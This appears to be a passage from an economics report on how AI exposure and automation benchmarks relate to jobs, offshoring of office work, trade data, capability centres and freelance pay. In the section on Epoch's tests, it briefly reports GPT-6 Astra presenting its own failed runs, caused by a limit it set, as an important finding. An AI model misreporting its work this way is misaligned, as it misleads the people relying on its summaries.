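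Other measures are based on how people already use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, using software that keeps the conversations private. The first report, in February 2025, found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. In 57% of the conversations, people worked with the model, for example by revising a draft together, and in the other 43% they mostly handed the task over.

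Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), also at Anthropic, combined these data with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to create a measure they call observed exposure. It gives more weight to tasks that people hand over completely to AI. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed use covered 33%.

Measures of use don't depend on guesses about what AI can do, but they miss tasks that people do with other companies' models. They also don't show whether the AI did the task well, or whether the person asking was a professional, so a student who asks Claude to explain depreciation could be counted as an accountant.

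### A bookkeeper on both scales

Nearly every measure ranks bookkeeping among the jobs easiest to send abroad or automate. Blinder's decision tree puts it in Category I, the most offshorable, because a bookkeeper doesn't have to work at a particular place in the US or near a particular team. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, and the ILO's index puts them in its highest exposure group.

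Eloundou and colleagues assessed jobs task by task. In their middle measure, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone can halve the time it takes, and counts half if doing so requires extra software. The table applies this rule to four tasks, and its ratings are only illustrative.

| Bookkeeping task (illustrative) | What would halve the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to suppliers about missing invoices | A chatbot | 1 |
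| Entering invoices | AI linked to the accounts | 0.5 |
| Looking into odd payments | AI linked to the accounts | 0.5 |
| Talking the owner through a bad month | Nothing yet | 0 |

The job's average exposure is 0.5, but it would be 0.25 if tasks that need the extra software counted as unexposed and 0.75 if they counted as fully exposed.

Both kinds of measure agree about the first three tasks, but their agreement isn't two independent pieces of evidence, because both are based on whether the inputs and outputs are digital and whether anyone has to be present. They disagree about the conversation with the owner. Blinder's tree classifies the whole job as one that can be sent abroad, while the AI score classifies the conversation as a task for a person. A bookkeeper in Manila can explain a bad month over video, though perhaps less well than someone who knows the town.

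Other occupations score high on only one of the two measures. An assembler's work can move abroad with the factory, but a language model is little help with it. AI can help public relations specialists because it writes well, but a foreign worker is a weak substitute for them.

### Real freelance projects

Exposure scores don't show whether AI could complete work that someone would pay for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test this. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied examples of their work, and the developers collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

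An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. For each project, three human experts compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, and GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%, or about four. With so few successes, the ranking of the early models meant very little. Of the failed projects, 46% were of poor quality, sometimes looking like a child's work, and 36% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped too soon. The successes included sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

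The best score rose more than sixfold in under a year. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The published results don't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

Some of the improvement came from spending more. The earlier agents had a budget of $30 a project, while the new ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent that produced it kept revising it. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer's fee. The actual cost was lower, because the researchers set a cap that they expected most projects not to reach. But it was probably far higher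 than in other tests, where AI looks almost free at a couple of dollars a task.

The researchers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% where human judges gave 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could discover only by opening the file in the right program. A client would have to do the same, so this kind of work takes effort to check even when it looks finished.

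The projects that took people longest weren't the hardest for AI. Models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. The time a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least outside fields like software.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields and includes a lot of 3D modelling, video, audio and architecture. An automation rate of 15.8% on the index therefore doesn't measure the share of office work that AI can do. The rate could be too low for bookkeeping and too high for jobs that consist mostly of meetings.

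### GDPval and its successors

OpenAI's GDPval, the source of the earlier figures on review costs, is closer to ordinary office work. Its tasks involve producing spreadsheets, presentations, legal documents and similar work, and experts compare a model's version with a person's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, won or drew 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*.

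OpenAI's later models did far better. It reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The same models' results on the Remote Labor Index are strikingly different:

| OpenAI model | GDPval: won or drew against a professional | Remote Labor Index: projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The improvement in the middle column could save a firm a lot of money. If the AI's cost and the review time stayed the same, raising the success rate from 39% to 85% would cut the expected cost of a GDPval task from about $307 to $141. Review would account for $86 of the $141.

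The published GDPval scores for the newest models compare them with other AI models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the tasks itself and rates models by comparing their work in pairs. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, and Fable 5.2 has 1830. With a margin of error of about 26 points either way, the two are nearly tied. An older model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is set at 1600 on this scale. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time, but the ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

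OpenAI no longer gives GDPval much prominence, and the launch results in its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, leave it out. They include AutomationBench, which tests multi-step work across business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores suggest that AI is improving fast but is further from completing multi-step office work than from writing a good document.

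### Why exposed tasks didn't add up to finished projects

In 2025, a high share of tasks were exposed to AI even though AI finished a low share of projects, because exposure includes partial help. A task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes a person, while a freelance project passes only if nobody has to fix it. If AI can do nine of a project's ten steps perfectly, the project is 90% exposed, but AI can't finish it. Errors also accumulate over successive steps, as in the earlier five-step example, so even an AI that could do all ten would need to be about 98% reliable at each to finish four projects out of five.

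The kind of work also differed. Eloundou and colleagues rated what language models could do, mostly with text, while many of the freelance projects needed 3D models, video or audio. This difference probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores.

GDPval made the work easier than it is in an office, because someone had already defined each task and collected the files it needed. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks were too self-contained. In an actual job, finding out what the client wants and locating last year's figures can take as long as the task itself.

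The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. The gap between partial and complete success therefore remained in late 2026, as measured in a single test with the same models and tasks.

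Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a manager who read only the summary might have believed it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch's later test of those two models and four others had the same outcome, with none meeting the standard for an employee. The sample is small, and a research organisation's standards may be stricter than most offices'. The result does not contradict reports that AI agents finish long software tasks, since Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

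Still, AI is becoming able to do more of these tasks, one at a time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that AI is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though it still falls well short in some important areas. But he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

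An AI draft that is rejected can still save a lot of labour. If the draft meets 65% of the criteria, a professional might finish the rest in half the usual time, and the firm could take on twice the work or employ half the people. The completion rate measures how often AI can finish a project without a person, so a firm may need far fewer hours of work even when the rate is low.

### How well the scores have predicted changes in jobs

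Blinder, like Frey and Osborne, had a decade or two in mind, and most of that time has passed. Far fewer than 22% of US jobs have moved abroad, and the share that has disappeared is far below 47%. Blinder's figure was never a forecast, so this doesn't refute it, but the figure was a poor guide to what would happen. Simanaitis (2019) notes in *Offshored?* that by 2019 Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at Upwork, was reassessing it in a report called "Overboard on Offshore Fears". The outcome counts more against Frey and Osborne's 47%, because they meant it as a risk of automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that the AI tools of the 2010s raised similar fears without widespread effects on employment.

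Blinder's rankings may have been more accurate than his totals. The US had about 1.8 million bookkeeping clerks when he put them in Category I and about 1.5 million in 2023, a fall of roughly a sixth while total employment grew. The decline fits the ranking, but it was slow, and ordinary accounting software could explain it as well as offshoring could.

Newer exposure scores are good at predicting where people use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of the tasks they observed people doing with Claude were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed in 2023, based on raters' guesses about a new technology.

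Predicting AI use is easier than predicting job losses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that US companies adopting AI hired fewer junior staff, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. A bookkeeper presumably does much the same tasks in Copenhagen as in Chicago, so a score based on tasks can't explain the difference.

A low completion rate for AI agents hasn't reliably meant that a job is safe from AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% in online labour markets, before any agent could finish more than a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even if AI can't run a whole project, a client can stop hiring a translator once it produces a usable draft that needs only a few minutes of editing.

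Scores for single occupations also don't account for what happens when displaced workers look for new jobs. A bookkeeper who loses her job will probably apply for work in payroll or billing, where AI exposure is also high and other former bookkeepers are applying. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that an occupation closely linked to highly affected ones may be more exposed than its own score implies.

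## How much office work has moved abroad

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) tested whether the US jobs that Blinder had considered offshorable more than ten years earlier had since moved abroad. He matched Blinder's scores, which rank occupations by how easily they could move abroad, to Census Bureau data on job growth in 414 occupations. If many of these jobs had moved abroad, the high-scoring occupations should have grown more slowly than the rest. Ozimek found no statistically significant relationship between score and growth, whether he counted every occupation equally or gave larger ones more weight.

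However, more Americans in these jobs had started working at home. Across all occupations, the share of workers at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017. Over the last decade of that period, it rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Ozimek concluded that researchers had worked out which jobs people could do remotely, but had overlooked that firms might give those jobs to other Americans.

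Ozimek's employer, Upwork, earns money when firms hire remotely, but his employment results come from public data. A bigger weakness is that he couldn't observe how fast each occupation would have grown without offshoring. Suppose the number of US programmers would have grown by 30%, but offshoring reduced that growth to 10%. If other occupations also grew by 10%, his comparison would find no effect, even though about 15% of the potential programming jobs had gone abroad. This is a realistic concern because demand for computer work was rising. His test is good evidence against the loss of tens of millions of jobs, but not against smaller losses.

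### What offshoring did to workers

Measuring those smaller losses means separating offshoring from other influences on hiring. When demand for services rises, for example, firms hire more people at home and import more, which makes imports look harmless. Liu and Trefler (2011), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, tried to correct for this. They followed individual US workers from one March to the next between 1996 and 2007, and estimated how the growth of service imports from China and India affected them.

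Ten years of growth in these imports increased moves to lower-paying occupations by 17% and moves to higher-paying ones by 4%. Nine more workers in every 1,000 became unemployed, an increase that Liu and Trefler considered large. Earnings fell by 2.3% for workers who stayed in their occupations.

The cost to people who moved down is less certain. Liu and Trefler estimate that these workers lost 13.9% of their annual earnings, assuming they were otherwise like everyone else. But people who leave an occupation may have been less suited to it, and when Liu and Trefler allowed for this, they found no statistically significant effect on earnings.

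These effects came from a fairly small amount of trade. In 2007, US imports of telecommunications, computer and information services from all countries were $22.5 billion, according to FRED's *Imports of Services*. Trade in these services is much larger now, and its effects may be too, though not necessarily in proportion.

Other researchers found that the losses fell mostly on less skilled staff. In *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, Crinò (2010) estimated the effect separately for more than 100 US occupations between 1997 and 2006. He found that offshoring raised employment in high-skilled occupations and lowered it in medium- and low-skilled ones. Geishecker and Görg, in *Services Offshoring and Wages*, found that it reduced the real wages of low- and medium-skilled workers in the UK, while skilled workers may have gained. In these early data, a degree still offered considerable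 protection, though Baldwin expected that protection to weaken.

### Firms that grew and firms that shrank

Two studies of European firms reached opposite conclusions about employment. Eppinger (2017), in *Service Offshoring and Firm Employment*, used records of nearly all German firms' service imports from 2002 to 2013. To isolate the effect of these imports on employment, he relied on changes that began abroad. For example, if India became better at exporting engineering services to the rest of the world, a German firm that already bought them from India benefited more than one that didn't. When such changes led firms to import 10% more services, their German employment rose by about 0.5% to 0.8%, or five to eight people in a firm of 1,000.

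*The Labor-market Effects of Service Offshoring* (Kässi, 2022) compared Finnish firms that started to offshore services between 2009 and 2011 with a mix of firms that didn't, weighted to match the offshoring firms' staffing, pay and productivity from 2002 to 2009. In the long run, the offshoring firms paid about 3% more, but their employment was about 11 percentage points lower. These differences took several years to appear.

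In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, the productivity effect is larger for firms that already do more abroad, which could explain much of the disagreement. As the model predicts, Eppinger found larger gains in firms that already offshored more, and effects close to zero in firms that had just started. Kässi studied only firms that had just started, and followed them for longer.

Neither study measures the effect on a whole country. A German firm with lower costs may grow by taking customers from another German firm, whose staff then lose their jobs. Eppinger also considered whether the imports replaced work that German suppliers used to do. He thought this wasn't the main explanation, because the gains were larger among service firms, which are more likely to do such work themselves.

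These studies suggest that service offshoring did some harm, but that the harm was limited. Some people lost their jobs or part of their pay because of it, mostly in less skilled office work, while many of the firms that offshored the most kept hiring at home.

### The trade record

The causal studies mostly cover the years before 2014, and trade has grown a great deal since. Exports of "digitally delivered" services, which reach the buyer over computer networks, grew by 10% in 2025 to $5.26 trillion, or 15.2% of all world exports, according to the World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026).

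| Digitally delivered services, 2025 | Exports ($bn) | Growth in exports | Imports ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 815 | 10% | 490 |
| United Kingdom | 552 | 13% | 264 |
| Ireland | 463 | 8% | 466 |
| India | 328 | 18% | 125 |
| China | 245 | 11% | 166 |
| Philippines | 24 | 6% | below 29 |

The US sells far more of these services than it buys, so a general reduction in this trade would probably eliminate some American jobs as well as save others. India's exports are growing the fastest of the six, and at 18% a year they would double in a little over four years. The Philippines, the other country most associated with offshore office work, has only about 0.5% of the market.

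Developing economies as a group are slowly increasing their share of exports of services that can be delivered digitally. The UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, counts these services whether or not firms actually deliver them digitally, so its totals are somewhat higher than the WTO's. According to UNCTAD's *International trade*, developing economies exported about $1.3 trillion of these services in 2025, and developed economies almost $4.2 trillion. Developing economies' exports grew by 10% that year and developed economies' by 9%. If those growth rates continued, the developing economies' share would take about 50 years to rise from just under a quarter to a third.

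The change was faster between 2014 and 2024, when developing countries' exports grew by 8.6% a year and the world total by 6.4%, according to UNCTAD. At those rates, their share of the world total would reach a third in about 17 years. But the gains are concentrated. India, China and Singapore, which UNCTAD classes as developing, together exported $807 billion by the WTO's count, and UNCTAD warns of a widening gap between a few successful exporters and the rest.

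Sales are also an imperfect measure of the amount of work. A million dollars might pay five consultants in London or a hundred bookkeepers in Manila, and the trade figures would be the same. Lower-income countries therefore probably supply a much larger share of the hours worked than of the sales.

### What the US and Europe buy

Rich countries still buy most of their imported services from one another. In 2025, the US bought $102.3 billion of services from the UK and $60.7 billion from Canada, with India in third place, according to official data reported by Opportimes (2026). Figures in the California Chamber of Commerce's *India Trading Partner Portal* imply that the US imported about $48.7 billion of services from India that year. Totals in the US Trade Representative's *India* put the 2024 figure at about $41.6 billion. That would be a rise of about 17%, though data revisions could account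 for some of it.

The European Union's imports have a similar pattern. The EU bought €427.7 billion of "other business services", such as accounting, from outside the bloc in 2024, according to Eurostat. Its imports of all services from India came to €37.9 billion in 2025, according to provisional figures from the Council of the EU. Even if all of that were business services, it would equal less than a tenth of the EU's 2024 business services imports.

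The American figure of $48.7 billion would pay for about 1.6 million workers in India if each cost a US client $30,000 a year ($15 an hour for 2,000 hours), or just under a million at $50,000 each. US employment is roughly 160 million, so on these rough assumptions, work done in India for American clients is equivalent to at most about 1% of it. The true number could be lower, because the total includes travel and transport, or higher, if many workers cost less than $30,000. Either way, it is far below the 29 million jobs in Blinder's two most offshorable categories.

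### What the statistics inflate and what they miss

Some of the recorded growth in services trade doesn't involve any work moving abroad. A multinational can place its patents or software rights in a low-tax country and have its other offices pay to use them, and each payment counts as a service import. Keller and Vicard (2026), in *Two Tales of Recent Globalization*, estimate that 13 tax havens, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, accounted for over 25% of trade in modern services (mainly business, financial and computer services and royalties) in 2023, up from about 12% in the late 1990s. These havens produce only 4% of world GDP.

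Keller and Vicard calculate that this trade grew 25% more between 2005 and 2022 with tax havens included than without them. Even without them, it grew much faster than trade in goods. Baldwin's claim that services have become the growing part of globalisation therefore still holds, but the size of the growth is a poor measure of how many jobs moved. Much of Ireland's large import and export totals in the table probably comes from accounting of this kind.

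Other work barely appears in the figures. Eppinger's German data leave out transactions below €12,500, so a Berlin company that pays a designer in Nairobi €1,000 a month would not show up. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that online freelance platforms handled more than $50 billion worldwide in 2020. That is about 1% of today's digitally delivered exports, so even if official statistics missed all of it, the totals would hardly change. The omission would matter more for a count of workers, since many freelancers charge little.

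Work done inside multinationals is a larger gap in the data. When a bank's Bangalore office does analysis for its London office, the bank can set the price itself, often with tax in mind. Few countries publish how much of their services trade takes place within firms. Keller and Vicard note that the US does so only for certain categories, such as intellectual property, where 72% of the trade is within firms. For the work that matters most here, such as accounting and programming done in a firm's own foreign office, the recorded value may therefore be a poor guide to how many people do it.

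### What remote workers are paid

Freelance platforms show more clearly what happens when workers in rich and poor countries compete for the same jobs. Brinatti and colleagues collected the profiles of 100,023 people in 183 countries from one of the largest platforms, in jobs from accounting to web development. The profiles include each person's hourly rate, test scores and client ratings. For some people, the data also include past jobs, with what each client paid and where the client was.

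Indian workers on the platform earned on average a third of what Americans did. Pay was about 0.22% higher for each 1% increase in the income per head of the worker's country, even after the researchers accounted for occupation, experience, test scores and the client's location. At that rate, a similar worker in a country ten times as rich would earn about 1.7 times as much. Location therefore still affected what similar workers earned, though pay varied much less than national income.

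Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in quality that test scores don't capture, such as fluency or knowledge of the client's market. The researchers tested this using exchange rates, since a fall in the rupee lowers what local employers pay in dollar terms without changing a programmer's skill. When a currency fell by 10% against the dollar, dollar pay on the platform for workers in that country fell by about 2%. This suggests that remote workers accept less partly because their alternatives at home pay less, so at least some of the saving to clients doesn't come from lower quality.

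The saving from hiring abroad is much smaller than Baldwin's comparisons imply. If distance multiplies the labour needed by 2.1, as in the earlier cost example, a firm would save 87% at the sixteenfold gap he reported between US and Colombian wages, but only 30% at a threefold gap like the one between Americans and Indians on the platform. Baldwin's "unexploited arbitrage" shrinks considerably once workers abroad can compete for the jobs and raise their prices.

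US employers on an online freelancing platform gave 79% of their jobs to people abroad, according to an earlier version of the study by Brinatti and colleagues (2021). This is compatible with Ozimek's finding that Upwork's American clients hired more freelancers from the US than from any other country, because the US can rank first and still have only a fifth of the jobs.

These clients chose to use a global platform, so their habits don't carry over to ordinary employers, but they show how much offshoring depends on the job, even when all of the work is remote. In the 2021 version, US clients sent abroad 96% of their contracts in international law, about a third of those in grant writing and 6% of those in tax law. As Baldwin and Dingel's argument about imperfect substitutes would suggest, an American tax lawyer who works from home faces little competition from a cheaper lawyer in Manila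 who doesn't know the US tax code.

Competition still affects Americans who stay on the platform. Brinatti and colleagues estimated that when the pay of a worker's competitors falls by 10%, the worker's own rate falls by about 7%. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimated about 5%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Offshoring can evidently reduce a freelancer's pay without taking the job away, which Ozimek could not have detected by counting jobs.

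### Did home working send jobs abroad?

The pandemic was a much larger test of remote work than any Ozimek had been able to study. Job adverts offering remote work tripled between 2019 and 2022, according to research that Brinatti and colleagues cite. Baldwin had argued that firms which learned to manage staff at home would find it easier to manage staff abroad. In a PwC survey that VoxEU described, 28% of employers planned to let people work from another country. But this could mean either hiring someone in Bogotá for a third of the pay or letting an existing employee spend the summer working from Portugal.

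Trade figures are consistent with the idea that some office jobs have moved abroad. The WTO reports that exports of computer services more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, to $1.22 trillion. But it attributes the recent growth to demand for computing capacity, data processing and software as firms adopted AI. Rising prices also inflate the total. Home working may have contributed, but these figures don't separate its effect from the others.

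Home working is likely to move office jobs abroad slowly, because it removes only one obstacle to hiring there, the habit of having everyone in the building. An employer who lets a trusted accountant work from home doesn't have to find, vet or train anyone. Replacing her with someone in India requires all of that, along with a way to check the work.

### Global capability centres

For large companies, the clearest change is the growth of global capability centres, which are offices that a multinational owns in a lower-wage country to do its own professional work, from payroll to product design. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, counted more than 1,700 of them in the country in the 2024 financial year, with about 1.9 million staff. The Indian government projects that the centres will contribute 3.5% of GDP by 2030 (Patnaik, 2026, *Services Across Borders*).

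Official US data give a sense of the same trend. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Trade Relations* reports that affiliates of American companies had 1.7 million employees in India in 2022, though that number includes people in factories and shops as well as offices.

Patnaik built a model to explain why some firms open such centres while others just hire a foreign supplier or stay at home. Her illustrative numbers set the foreign wage at 40% of the home wage:

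| How the firm organises its work (illustrative) | Share done abroad | Extra cost of coordination | Cost per unit of work | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at home | 0% | None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Buys from a foreign supplier | 40% | 15% | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Owns a capability centre | 80% | 35% | 0.70 | 1.2 |

The centre saves 30% on each unit of work, compared with 13% for the supplier, but its fixed cost is six times as high. Only a very productive firm with a lot of work to send can recover that cost. If coordination gets cheaper, as it probably did when companies learned to run meetings by video, more firms find a centre worthwhile.

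In the model, savings also shrink as more centres open, because they compete for the same engineers and accountants and push up local wages. If the foreign wage in the table rose from 40% to 60% of the home wage, the centre's saving would fall from 30% to about 8%. Baldwin expected that wages abroad could rise a long way before the incentive to move work disappeared. In Patnaik's example, most of that incentive disappears while a large wage gap remains, because coordination is expensive.

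Capability centres matter for Baldwin's argument because they affect permanent staff at large companies, which freelance platforms hardly do. A company can move work without dismissing anyone in London by filling its next vacancy in Hyderabad, and no layoff notice or unemployment claim will record the change. But some of the 1.9 million jobs would never have existed at London salaries, so not every one is a job lost elsewhere.

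### Taxes and visa fees

The backlash that Baldwin predicted has so far come from politicians rather than protesters. In September 2025, US Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act. It would put a 25% tax on payments that American firms make to foreigners for services that benefit US consumers, and stop firms from deducting those payments from their taxable profits. At the end of 2025, the bill was still in committee.

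In the earlier cost example, such a law would remove most of the saving from remote work. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the local worker's $50 task costs the firm $39.50 after tax, and the remote worker's $31.50 task costs $24.90. If the firm paid the new tax on the remote worker's $22.50 in wages, and could deduct neither the wages nor the tax, the remote task's cost would rise to about $35.20. The saving would fall from about $14.60 to $4.30 per task. Firms would bring back work that was only slightly cheaper to do abroad.

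But some of that work would go to AI rather than back to people, because the bill would make offshore work more expensive without taxing AI. In the same example, AI with 20 minutes of local checking costs less than $15 after tax.

The second measure could instead send jobs abroad. Also in September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for applicants outside the country. American employers use these visas to bring in skilled foreign workers. Spread over the visa's usual first three years, the fee adds about $33,000 a year to the cost of employing such a worker in the US. An employer who won't pay it can hire an American, leave the job unfilled, or employ the same person in Bangalore or Toronto.

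Earlier visa restrictions suggest that many large firms respond by hiring abroad. The economist Britta Glennon estimated that after the US cut the number of H-1B visas in 2004, multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for every visa they were refused, and the most globalised firms hired about 0.9. Most of these hires were in India, China and Canada. If firms respond to the fee in the same way, it will speed up the growth of capability centres. A firm that already has an office in Hyderabad can hire a rejected applicant there within weeks.

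A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025, rejecting a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. The president's order set it to expire after 12 months unless he extended it, which is a short time for a company deciding whether to open an office abroad. Firms that already had offices abroad could respond much faster, so the first effects should appear in their hiring.

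## Whether AI replaces remote contractors or makes them more competitive

Freelancers who take single tasks through online platforms compete with both cheaper workers abroad and AI, since clients can switch to either without layoffs, visas or a new office. If AI mainly helps people abroad do better work, as Baldwin expects, they should win more of these tasks, but they should lose them if AI mainly does the work itself.

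AI could replace some remote contractors and also make the rest more competitive, because Baldwin's prediction is about foreign workers' share of the work, while the opposing prediction is about how much work is left for people. Suppose clients place 100 contracts, half of them abroad. If AI takes over 40 and foreign freelancers win 70% of the remaining 60, they gain on their rivals in rich countries, but their contracts fall from 50 to 42.

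Foreign freelancers have less to gain from increasing their share of jobs when that share is already large. In the 2021 figures from Brinatti and colleagues, US employers on one platform already gave 79% of their jobs to people abroad. If the number of jobs fell by more than 21%, foreign freelancers would lose work even if they won every remaining job.

### Telework and automation in Japan

In *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?*, Baldwin and Okubo (2023) asked whether AI and "remote intelligence", Baldwin's label for human work delivered from a distance, help or replace each other. They began with what they call the globotics quadrant diagram. Like Baldwin's 2022 sorting of US jobs, it plots occupations by how easily machines could do the work and how easily people could do it from home.

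Researchers found no clear relationship between scores for how easily an occupation can be automated and how easily it can be done from home. They concluded that AI's effect on remote contractors could not be the same in every occupation. The scores also vary with who does the rating. Japanese versions rate legal work as far easier to automate in Japan than in the US, but harder to do from home.

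Their main evidence comes from a survey of about 10,000 Japanese workers, run in seven waves from March 2020 to June 2022. The pandemic served as a kind of experiment because it pushed firms into telework without directly forcing them to automate office tasks. Telework rose from 6% of workers to 25% around the end of Japan's first state of emergency, then settled at about 16%. Telework and automation software would look like complements if the software spread fastest where telework did, and like substitutes if it spread more slowly there.

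In a survey, workers reported which of 16 kinds of software they used. In 2020, the occupations that used the most telework software, such as Zoom and Slack, also used the most automation software. Over the next two years, growth in the use of telework software was positively correlated with growth in the use of software that does repetitive tasks. Its correlation with growth in the use of software for managing staff and accounts was near zero or slightly negative. In survey responses from September 2021, the more people in an occupation expected to telework, the more expected AI to assist or replace them, with a correlation of 0.86.

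This is weak evidence about foreign freelancers because the survey measured telework by workers in Japan, not hiring abroad. The survey included a question about whether overseas companies would take over some of the workers' tasks, which is closer to Baldwin's argument, but the 0.86 correlation uses expected telework instead. The data also end five months before ChatGPT came out.

A firm with a large technology budget buys all kinds of software, so IT engineers and researchers would use a lot of software for both telework and automation even if neither kind made the other more useful. The software for repetitive tasks also includes contactless technology such as automated checkouts, which firms had good reason to buy during a pandemic. Baldwin and Okubo also point out that they surveyed only people who had jobs. If software had replaced half a department, the remaining half might well have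 reported more telework and more automation.

In a later column, *Software automation and teleworkers as complements and substitutes*, Baldwin and Okubo called their own evidence weak and preliminary. They wrote that chatbots were replacing some low-end call-centre staff, but that offshore workers with excellent AI tools could provide a better service, so ChatGPT might not threaten countries that export office work.

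### American and South African freelancers

Baldwin tested the second half of that argument in an experiment with Michael Wade and Benjamin Bjerkan-Wade. According to Baldwin's slides, they hired 200 online workers with university degrees and divided them into four groups of 50: Americans with AI, Americans without it, South Africans with AI and South Africans without it. Each person drafted an email, came up with an advertising concept and analysed sales growth data. The researchers used automated text analysis to score the answers on qualities such as professionalism, cultural sensitivity and technical accuracy.

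The American workers scored higher than the South Africans on every task, with or without AI. AI raised both groups' scores but helped the South Africans more, so the gap narrowed. The researchers then paid American professionals to judge whether each of the 600 answers came from a US or a foreign worker. The judges were right 60% of the time when the writer hadn't used AI, and did about as well as chance when the writer had. Wade and colleagues concluded that AI makes foreign remote workers more interchangeable with domestic ones and could change whom firms hire.

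But 60% was already close to chance. We would expect that score if the judges recognised the origin of one answer in five and guessed the rest, so even without AI, most answers gave no useful clue to where the writer lived. South Africa is also an easy case, because many professionals there work in English every day. Someone in Hanoi might gain more from AI's help with language but could still know less about what American clients want.

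A larger problem is that the experiment had no group in which AI did the tasks alone. If a client could have got an equally good email by giving ChatGPT the same request, the client would need neither the American nor the South African, even though the two would be close substitutes for each other. AI can narrow the gap between two workers by doing more of the work for both, so a narrower gap is consistent with AI either replacing remote contractors or making them more competitive.

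### Language and skill gaps in larger samples

Hiring data also show some levelling, though the effect is small. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) describes a study by Cao and Li that compared native and non-native English-speaking freelancers on Upwork over the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. The market declined overall, but non-native speakers lost less. Non-native speakers who were fluent in English also made more connections with clients in rich countries.

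Cao and Li then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, in November 2021. If ChatGPT explained the whole gain, they should have found no effect with the earlier date.

| Relative gain of non-native speakers | After ChatGPT | In the test a year earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
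| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

Non-native speakers were evidently already catching up with native speakers before ChatGPT. A crude subtraction of one estimate from the other suggests that ChatGPT accounted for less than half of their gain in earnings and almost none of their gain in jobs. The split between native and non-native speakers also only roughly matches the split between rich and poor countries, since a consultant in Berlin is probably a non-native speaker and a copywriter in Johannesburg may be a native one.

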